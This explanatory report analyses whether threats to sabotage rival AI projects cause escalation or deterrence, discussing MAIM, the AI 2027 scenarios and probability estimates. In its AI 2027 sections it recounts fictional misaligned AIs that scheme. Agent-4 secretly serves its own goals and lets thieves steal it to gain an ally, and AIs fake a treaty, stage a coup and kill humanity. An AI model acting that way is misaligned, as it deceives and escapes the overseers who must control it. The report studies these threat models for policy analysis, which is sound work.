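# Sabotage of rival AI projects: cause of escalation or means of deterrence?

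## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project, and what makes deterrence stable

Sabotage of a rival's AI project is any deliberate act by a state to slow, damage or disable it. It can range from covert tampering with software to missile strikes on datacenters, the buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems. Strategists discuss sabotage mainly in connection with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They disagree about whether the ability to attack such projects makes war between great powers more or less likely.

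Suppose one state is about six months from superintelligence. A rival knows this, is too far behind to catch up, and has missiles and hackers that can reach the leader's datacenters. The rival's ability to sabotage the project could lead to war, if it attacks and the leader retaliates, or keep the peace, if the leader foresees an attack and slows down or lets inspectors in. These facts alone don't determine which will happen.

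Physical attacks on datacenters have already happened. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three datacenters belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters, according to *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks in the Gulf. The strikes in Russia and Ukraine show that drones can reach datacenters, but because the two countries were already at war, they are little evidence of whether a state at peace would bomb one to stop an AI project. Some people want governments to consider it. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a proposal to strike Chinese datacenters to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence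 (roughly, AI that matches humans across most tasks).

### What the rival fears

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest account of the rival's motive. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if the leading state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals can no longer resist effectively. For example, AI might make it possible to track submarines and locate every mobile missile launcher, while a new missile defence stopped any missiles that survived. A country has little deterrent if an enemy can find and destroy its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a smaller advantage, which they call "subnuclear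 dominance". A state might gain it with a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure, for instance, even though the rival's nuclear forces stay intact.

The paper lists these weapons as possibilities without working out the engineering. Nobody knows whether any of them is feasible, but the rival has to decide whether to attack before anyone finds out.

A rival is no safer if the leading state loses control of the AI it has built, and the rival has no say in how much of that risk the leader takes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an AI far more capable than people might be impossible to contain, and that the damage would spread beyond the country that built it. They also expect governments in a race to accept considerable risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues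 argue that officials who believe the alternative is losing to an enemy might accept a chance of disaster above ten percent.

So the rival has reason to fear both the project's success and its failure. A project could also stay under control and yield only somewhat better AI, but even that may not reassure the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one possible outcome of an American crash programme in which the United States keeps control and gets no new superweapon, but China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

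A lead of a few months usually matters little between ordinary industrial competitors. The argument that it matters in AI rests on intelligence recursion, which means fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, which on paper is the labour of a million researchers. They assume that this might speed up progress tenfold, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that rate, a state that starts the recursion three months before its rival has made two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress by the time the rival begins. Nobody has measured the speedup, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration. If progress merely doubled in speed, the same head start would yield six months' worth of ordinary progress,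 and there would be much less urgency.

If a rival believes the larger figure, it has a motive to strike preventively, that is, to attack now because it expects the threat to be greater or harder to stop later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack, China tested its bomb in 1964, and the feared war did not follow. The episode is evidence that governments consider preventive strikes but can decide against them.

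### How a threat restrains

The hopeful reading of the opening case depends on deterrence, which means discouraging a state from doing something by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains that Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of deterrence theory during the Cold War, separated coercion from brute force. A rival that bombs the datacenters is using brute force, which leaves the leader nothing to decide. A rival that threatens to bomb them is trying to coerce the leader, so the outcome depends on what the leader decides.

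Schelling also distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or stop something already under way. With the leader six months from its goal, the rival's demand looks more like compellence. Such a demand is probably harder to meet, because a government that halts a running project under threat is visibly giving in, while one that never starts can say it didn't want the project.

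Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. The usual example is an army large enough to defeat an invasion at the border. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties beyond failure, such as economic sanctions or nuclear escalation. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, surveys the research on both in a chapter of Osinga and Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021). He reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable. An invader can see the troops in its path but may doubt that the defender would carry out a threat to punish. During the Cold War, for example, people doubted that an American president would "sacrifice New York for Paris". In the case of AI, wrecking the leading state's project would be denial, and attacking that state's power grid or ports in response would be punishment.

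Either kind of threat needs a red line, an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Taiwan as an example. American policy there is deliberately vague, but the implied line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. Mazarr partly blames vagueness about red lines for the wars in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. In both cases the United States would not say clearly what it would do, and the attackers convinced themselves that they could present it with an accomplished fact. Even when a line is clear, a rival can get around it by "salami slicing", taking a series of steps each too small to justify a response.

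A threat is credible when the other side believes that the state making it has both the means and the will to carry it out. It can deter a government even if it is not certain to succeed. American troops in Europe during the Cold War could not have stopped an all-out Soviet offensive, but they helped deter one because an attack would have killed Americans and made it much harder for Washington to stay out of the war. Similarly, the threat of sabotage can deter a government even though sabotage may well be unable to stop an AI project for good.

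Credible threats still fail against a state that thinks it has no alternative. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, against poor odds, because its leaders believed the country otherwise faced ruin. Mazarr concludes from such cases that threats work best when combined with reassurance. The target has to believe it will be left alone if it complies. In the opening case, a leading state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to slow down and some reason to hurry.

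Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. If two countries each keep all their nuclear bombers on a few open airfields, whoever attacks first destroys the other's force on the ground. Both know this, so in a crisis each has to worry that the other is about to attack, even if neither wants a war. If they instead put their nuclear weapons on submarines that the enemy can't find, the advantage of striking first disappears.

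### Mutual assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union arrived at the second arrangement. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. The US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, described the American side of this arrangement in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). He argued that the country needed an ability to retaliate that would survive the worst plausible first strike, and that the Soviet leadership believed in. The United States then had 1,000 missile launchers in underground silos, 656 more on submarines, most of them at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.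 On those figures, a surprise attack would have had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to keep retaliation below that level. McNamara used "first-strike capability" to mean the power to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation. Neither side could gain by attacking as long as neither had that capability.

By this logic, missile defences were dangerous, because a defence too thin to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Striking first would then start to look possible, and the Soviet Union would have to plan for it. McNamara expected it to respond by building more missiles. The University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*, a summary of the speech in which he announced a limited system aimed at China, quotes him on the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He had made the same case against Nike-X, a proposed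 American defence system. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he argued that the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to overwhelm it, leaving the United States no better protected after spending billions of dollars. In June 1967 he explained this over lunch to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was bemused (National Security Archive, 2021).

Five years later the two governments signed the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (1972), or ABM Treaty. They wrote in the preamble that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. Each side agreed not to defend its whole territory. It could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a protocol of 1974 reduced the two sites to one. The U.S. Department of State (1972)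 told the president that the United States would have to abandon a site already under construction in Montana. Each government would check the other's compliance with its own technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew, after President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, according to the summary in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

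For three decades, two enemies agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make a similar agreement not to fortify their AI datacenters.

The parallel with nuclear deterrence is weakest on crisis stability. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate tomorrow. The rival in the opening case cannot count on being able to act later. It can destroy the datacenters now, but in six months the leader may have a system that can defend them, or copies of it in places the rival doesn't know about. The case for attacking at once therefore grows stronger as the project nears success. Nuclear weapons still matter, because the leader may well have them, and a missile strike on its datacenters would then be a strike on the territory of a nuclear power.

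### Two pictures of sabotage

In the first picture, sabotage intensifies the race. Narrative forecasts such as AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describe roughly this sequence. The rival attacks, or the leading state suspects that it has, so the leading state guards its project more closely and works faster. It becomes less willing to take safety precautions that slow it down, and it may strike back. The rival then faces a more hostile opponent with a better-protected project, which gives it more reason to try something worse.

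In the second picture, the threat of sabotage deters states before anyone attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), where every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so none makes one. The leading state gives up its attempt because it expects to lose its datacenters and the money. Its rival then has nothing to fear and no reason to attack. A government that accepts this picture should make its threats clear and leave its own projects open to attack, which is nearly the opposite of what it should do under the first picture.

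Much of the disagreement depends on facts about AI projects and the attacks on them. One is how well, and how soon, a state can see what a rival's project is doing. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but from outside, the start of an intelligence recursion might look like ordinary heavy use of a datacenter. A state that can't tell the difference will either miss the start of the recursion or attack something harmless.

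Attribution means establishing whether a failure was an attack and, if so, who carried it out. If the leading state can't trace a ruined training run to anyone, the rival may get away with it, which makes sabotage tempting and war less likely. But the leading state may also guess wrong about the cause. If it mistakes an attack for an ordinary fault, it learns nothing about the rival's resolve.

The last is recovery time, how long a sabotaged project needs to return to where it stood. Its effect depends on the lead, which is how far ahead in time a project is of its nearest rival. A leader that is nine months ahead and recovers in three weeks will still finish first, and it now has a grievance. If recovery takes a year, the rival may overtake it, which would give the former leader a reason to attack.

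## How AI 2027 and other forecasts portray sabotage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. It splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a leading forecaster. They and their co-authors offer the story as a prediction, not as advice. They wrote it one period at a time without choosing an ending in advance, and drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

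The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that the medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so capable that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming.

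In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly. It was also somewhat more confident in them, because it had an improved model and better evidence. These timelines are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Shorter timelines leave governments less time to prepare, but they don't make it more likely that governments will behave as they do in the story.

### February 2027: a theft and a failed reprisal

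In AI 2027, China enters the race late. By mid-2026 it has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. Both companies are fictional. The Chinese government pools the country's AI research and starts building a huge datacenter beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Communist Party members already talk about blockading or invading Taiwan to deprive the West of its advantage in chips.

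In AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The copy is valuable because Agent-2 roughly triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The theft is espionage rather than sabotage, since OpenBrain still has its model and loses only part of its lead.

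The American president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now 40 percent of China's AI computing power is at the Tianwan site, where engineers have cut its outside connections and isolated teams from one another. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both governments move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, and DeepCent hurries to put Agent-2 to work.

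The cyberattacks are a weak punishment, and they don't stop China from using what it stole. It is hard to say how much they add to the tension, because the theft, the cyberattacks and the troop movements all happen in the same month. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the theft had already heightened the sense of an arms race before the president responded, and the talk of invading Taiwan began before the theft.

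### August to November 2027: plans for strikes and offers of a treaty

By August, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research 25-fold, while DeepCent's provide a tenfold speedup. China is only two months behind, but American companies own 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China owns 10 percent, so the gap is likely to grow. The White House draws up plans in case the American lead is threatened. One is to seize the datacenters of OpenBrain's domestic competitors and give them to OpenBrain. The White House also asks the Pentagon for a plan for kinetic attacks on Chinese datacenters, to be used as a last resort.

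In Beijing, the doves suggest trying harder to steal the next model. The hawks urge action against Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. A war there would also be an indirect attack on the American project, because it would cut off OpenBrain's chip supply. China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty but makes no progress.

In AI 2027, the US government asks for a plan to bomb Chinese datacenters while it is ahead in the AI race. In the case that opened this report, a trailing state threatens the leader, and the threat might persuade the leader to stop. An American strike on DeepCent would instead protect the American bid for dominance. Real proposals to strike Chinese datacenters follow the same logic. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes one that the think tank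 CNAS published in September 2026. A think tank's report is far from a Pentagon plan, but this one appeared almost a year before the point in the story when the government asks for its plan.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals.

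Sabotage plays a different role in October than it did in February. The committee is in trouble partly because the available sabotage is either too weak or too dangerous to use. If the United States could have delayed DeepCent by several months without bombing anything, the committee could have paused Agent-4 and kept the US lead.

In November, with DeepCent three months behind, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. Both countries build up arms through 2028, each on the advice of its own AI. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a single successor that the two AIs design together. The deal is a sham because both AIs are misaligned and the successor serves those AIs. The United States and China never go to war, but the successor kills everyone in 2030.

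### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker but more transparent model and loses its lead. By December 2027 the two countries' AI systems are about equally capable, and both countries are launching cyberattacks on each other's projects with partial success. American attacks, and the threat of them, slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, partly because DeepCent has to check its training data repeatedly in case someone has tampered with it. OpenBrain loses time in similar ways, but less of it.

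China now wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one, because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power and China expects that advantage to become a lead it can never close. At this point AI 2027 cites the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, published a month earlier. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They reach no agreement, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts the technical means of checking on the other.

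By February 2028 the United States is slowing China's progress by 40 percent, a figure that again includes the slowdown from China's own defences. OpenBrain's AI warns the president that racing ahead might provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. The president races ahead anyway, reckoning that China may not fight and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. The threat of war fails to deter the United States, perhaps partly because the threat is vague. China sets no clear red line, so the president can always hope that the next step won't cross one.

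In the more hopeful ending, the two governments sign a treaty in the summer of 2028 and start replacing their chips with ones that can run only an AI bound by the treaty. But China's AI is misaligned and has secretly betrayed China in the negotiations. Around 2030, the Chinese government falls in a coup that the AI systems on both sides have planned for years, so even in this ending China's fear of losing the race turns out to be justified.

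### How much damage the authors expect

The main story describes only the February cyberattacks in any detail. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by scenario co-author Romeo Dean, estimates the effect of a continuing campaign on both sides. Its estimates are based on the race ending. The progress multiplier in the table is how many times faster a company's algorithmic research goes with the help of its AI systems than without them.

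| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the US slows DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| How much China slows OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| DeepCent's progress multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's progress multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |

Dean illustrates a slowdown of 10 percent with a multiplier of 25 that would otherwise have been 27.78. (Dean presents this as China's effect on OpenBrain in August 2027, but the table gives 3 percent for that effect, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) By the same arithmetic, DeepCent's multiplier in December would be about 333 instead of 200 without American sabotage. OpenBrain's is 1,000, so the United States would be well ahead even if it did not sabotage DeepCent.

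The December figure rests on little evidence. Ten participants at a workshop in January 2025 gave a combined estimate that the American AI would have to be about 23 times better at hacking for sabotage to extend the United States' lead by a month within three months. Dean forecasts a fiftyfold advantage for OpenBrain by December 2027, which explains the large slowdown. In the forecast, China's precautions keep the damage small before then, and Dean tentatively expects defence to become stronger than offence on both sides during 2028.

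At first both sides try to hide their attacks, because a fault that nobody notices can hold a project back for weeks or months. Later they care less about being caught, since tensions are already high. In this forecast, then, hostility is at least as much a cause of open sabotage as a result of it.

### The argument behind the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues draw the lesson that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. By default the leading country gains a decisive advantage, so the others press for an agreement, and if they can't get one they may fight rather than submit. The authors don't set out the reasoning as a formal argument, but it seems to run roughly like this:

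1. Once AI systems do most AI research, a lead of a few months turns into a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Both governments come to believe this before either has superintelligence.
3. The government that is behind fears defeat, and the government that is ahead fears losing its lead.
4. Each therefore has a motive to sabotage the other's project, and cyberattacks come first because they are less likely than missiles to start a war.
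5. Cyberattacks on a hardened project don't delay it enough to change who is ahead.
6. The attacks still make both sides more hostile, so they guard their projects more closely and prepare for a fight.
7. The leader won't slow down alone, and it refuses a treaty for as long as it believes it is winning.
8. So the race goes on until the two sides fight, they make a deal, or the weaker one gives in.

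The one sabotage operation in the main story of *AI 2027* fails and raises tension, but eight months then pass without a strike. People who take the scenario as a warning that sabotage causes war therefore overstate what happens in it. Even the far more damaging campaign in Dean's forecast doesn't lead to war. The argument's conclusion would also hold without sabotage, because even if neither country could damage the other's datacenters, China would still fear defeat and the United States would still see no reason to stop.

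The story does support the narrower claim that a failed attack leaves the attacker facing an intact project and a more suspicious rival. That claim depends on cyberattacks doing little damage, which AI 2027 assumes based on its authors' judgement and a few small polls. If China could reliably cripple OpenBrain, the company's executives could hardly tell the president that they were winning, and both they and the president might find a treaty more attractive.

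The refusal to negotiate matters at least as much. In AI 2027, China asks for a treaty in August and again in November, and the United States refuses both times. An American government that was more afraid of its own AI, or less sure of its lead, might have accepted. The scenario evidently treats refusal as more plausible, but its earlier premises don't require it.

### Other scenarios

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of the scenario in a livelier style, gives his personal opinions in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025). He supposes that everybody knows the United States will reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as striking American datacenters, an attack that never happens in the scenario. Alexander compares this to Russia hearing, at the start of the nuclear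 age, that America will have the bomb next year. The leading country is also tempted to use its advantage while it lasts. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947 for that reason.

Nobody attacked, just as nobody attacked China's nuclear program in the 1960s. Alexander thinks the logic for attacking was sound and attributes American restraint to decency, but anyone who forecasts strikes over AI has to explain why AI would be different. Alexander also allows that the same dangerous period could lead to a deal and perhaps an international AI project, and leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

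The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario from early 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, comes close to a test of what sabotage adds to the story. Three American companies are within a month of one another, and China again steals Agent-2. This time the White House sends military and intelligence staff to guard the companies and tightens their contracts, but it orders no cyberattacks in return. The race is just as intense, because each company fears falling behind its domestic competitors. In this version at least, commercial rivalry drives the race as hostility between governments does in *AI 2027*.

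In October 2027 China steals a second model, Agent-4, and the United States doesn't retaliate because it doesn't notice the theft. Agent-4, which is misaligned and handles much of OpenBrain's security, lets the thieves in to gain an ally in China's leading AI. By early November, American intelligence can see that China has pulled ahead but doesn't know why. The president responds by moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor, Elaris Labs. The United States has also begun to consider a joint pause with China, after its own tests suggested that Agent-4 was dangerous.

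The AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its main plan, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, candidates in the 2028 American election debate four alternatives, which SmarterX lists: the United States could race ahead with light rules, use its lead for strong safety regulation, join a worldwide moratorium, or follow Plan B and "fight China" at the head of a coalition.

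Sabotage plays a larger part in Plan B than in any of the other stories. The coalition declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first, and it moves from cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters and chip factories to physical strikes. Years of sabotage delay China without stopping it, and by 2031 it is on course to reach superintelligence within the year. War therefore becomes tempting, and the president has to choose between it and letting superhuman AI systems take over the American project with fewer safeguards. The writers would advise the president to reject both, and they rank even a well-executed Plan B below Plan A and the moratorium.

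Friedman (2026), in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the writers individually give Plan A, their preferred plan, only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement, once signed, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

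## The argument that threatened sabotage deters

In *AI 2027*, the American president keeps racing because Chinese cyberattacks do little damage and Chinese threats of war are vague. Hendrycks and colleagues think a leading state would be far more exposed. Their argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of it.
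2. States are able to disable the projects that might build one.
3. A state that sees such a threat coming would rather disable the project than submit.
4. Governments know all this about one another, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.

Promises wouldn't remove the fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes wouldn't reassure Russia. They add that a state that started an intelligence recursion would alarm even its allies, who would also suffer if it lost control of the AI.

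Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can disable a project because the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and too hot to bury easily. They also call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A defender would have to fix all these weaknesses, which would slow its own research.

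The claim that governments would rather attack than submit is harder to support. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assert it, although they can point to the preventive strikes that Russell proposed and Washington considered. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, so sabotaging it is self-defence. That might persuade the attacker's own public, but a government whose datacenters have been sabotaged is unlikely to agree, and its opinion matters more for whether the conflict escalates.

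According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. The most frightened state with the means to attack therefore sets the limit on acceptable risk for everyone. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

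Rehman and colleagues doubt that the prospect of an attack would stop a determined government. A state that halts its project gives up about as much as it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue. The objection has some force, but the losses aren't quite equal, because a state that halts can still use its datacenters for ordinary AI services, which it couldn't do if missiles had destroyed them.

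### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers secretly make the project perform worse.
3. Overt cyberattack: hackers visibly disrupt datacenters or their power supply.
4. Kinetic attack: the state physically attacks the datacenters or the power plants that serve them.
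5. Broader hostilities: the state attacks or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

They put the theft of model weights on the second rung, even though the victim keeps its model, presumably because a stolen copy narrows the gap that the rival fears. By that classification, China's theft of Agent-2 is the first sabotage in *AI 2027*, and the American cyberattacks respond to it.

An escalation ladder lets a worried state start with milder actions. If the state leading in AI ignores one, the worried state can take a stronger one, showing how serious it is before anyone fires a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. But if cyberattacks fail, as they do in *AI 2027*, moving to kinetic attacks would be a very large escalation. Delaney notes that the United States probably couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional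 or nuclear warhead.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make the descriptive claim that states will behave this way, and say that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. They also make the normative claim that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is the safest course available, so governments should work to preserve it. In their April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that the paper blurs the two claims. A defender of the paper, commenting below the critique, concedes that it could have been clearer.

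Either claim could be true without the other. States might attack each other's AI projects as predicted and start a nuclear war by doing so, or they might ignore the idea even though adopting it would make them safer.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the normative claim by comparing their strategy with three others. They reject a hands-off policy because it would let terrorists obtain dangerous AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because they expect states to cheat unless someone threatens force. They think an American crash programme to monopolise superintelligence would provoke the attacks that MAIM describes.

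Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't resist. He values the slowdown as the chance that researchers use the extra time to learn how to prevent misalignment, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He values the race the same way, but with less time for research and a future that the United States dominates.

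Delaney gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose the extra time raises the chance of preventing misalignment from 50 to 80 percent, and someone thinks a shared future is worth 70 percent as much as an American one. The slowdown scores 0.56 and the race 0.50. If nuclear war scores zero, threatening sabotage loses its advantage once it brings about an 11 percent chance of such a war. Someone who values a shared future as highly as an American one could accept a chance of almost 38 percent.

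Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, rate four strategies by their risks. They give a world where states threaten sabotage a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI. They rate an American national project to race for dominance high on both risks, and an internationally agreed halt low on both but difficult to achieve. These ratings are judgements, and the two researchers openly favour a halt. Still, they rate threatened sabotage as less risky than the American project, which is the comparison that matters most to Hendrycks and colleagues.

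### Delaney's estimate

Delaney also estimates the probability that the descriptive claim is true. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and he reduces the argument to three premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely | 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
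| The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | 60% |

Almost complete disempowerment means that the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. Delaney multiplies the three numbers (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) and puts the chance at about 25 percent.

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his definition, though, the attacks have already caused that delay before the United States decides whether to back down. The chance of a six-month delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States then backs down. Delaney says that he treats the premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need to, because the chance that all three hold is the product of conditional probabilities even when the premises depend on each other.

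Delaney's estimate also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters want most, in which the United States never races because it expects an attack. China then wouldn't attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate its probability. His 25 percent is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage works once it has begun than to the chance that the threat alone deters the United States.

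The other 75 percent of cases fall into three groups. In 30 percent, China doesn't expect to be disempowered. In 28 percent, it expects to be but either doesn't try to cause a six-month delay or fails to. In the remaining 17 percent, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome that people who warn of escalation have in mind. On Delaney's figures, this is about two-thirds as likely as the United States giving way.

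These are one person's guesses, and readers who commented on the essay made different ones. One put the total at about 60 percent for the milder forms of sabotage but thought direct strikes unlikely. Another was much more sceptical that China would be afraid. This reader thought that senior party officials would find the idea outlandish, and that the heads of Chinese technology companies would always assure them that China was only slightly behind.

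### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

The fear of domination depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage over countries with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of the race would get one in *Against racing to AGI*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review both sides of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

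In one of Delaney's examples, a country keeps its nuclear command systems off any outside network, which makes them hard to hack. In another, an attacker instead sends tiny drones to block the missile launchers with small explosions, but the drones probably wouldn't reach every launcher, and dozens of warheads might survive. That is far fewer than the 400 McNamara wanted for destroying Soviet society, but few presidents would knowingly accept the loss of several American cities to defeat China.

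Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. AI might keep improving gradually, with China a few months behind, and China could probably steal any model it couldn't build. The defender who commented on their critique replies that an intelligence recursion could quickly widen the gap. Theft also helps less if the thief has too few chips to make full use of the model.

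Others think people can't settle the question. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers humans have traditionally ascribed to gods. On that view, a person wondering how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state is like a gorilla wondering how humans might defeat it. This is a good reason not to trust a list of countermeasures very far, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence could find every submarine. The first superintelligence might also be much less capable than later ones.

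Even a state that could defeat China might prefer not to. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a country win from one that lets it win with negligible harm to itself. If some Chinese warheads would survive an attack, or if a war would interrupt an economic boom at home, the United States might leave China alone. It could try to reassure China in advance, for instance by designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But China would have to rely heavily on trust, because it would have little means of enforcing such a promise afterwards.

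Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on whether they are right. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. That would also keep MAIM from working, because a government that doesn't fear a rival's project has no reason to threaten it.

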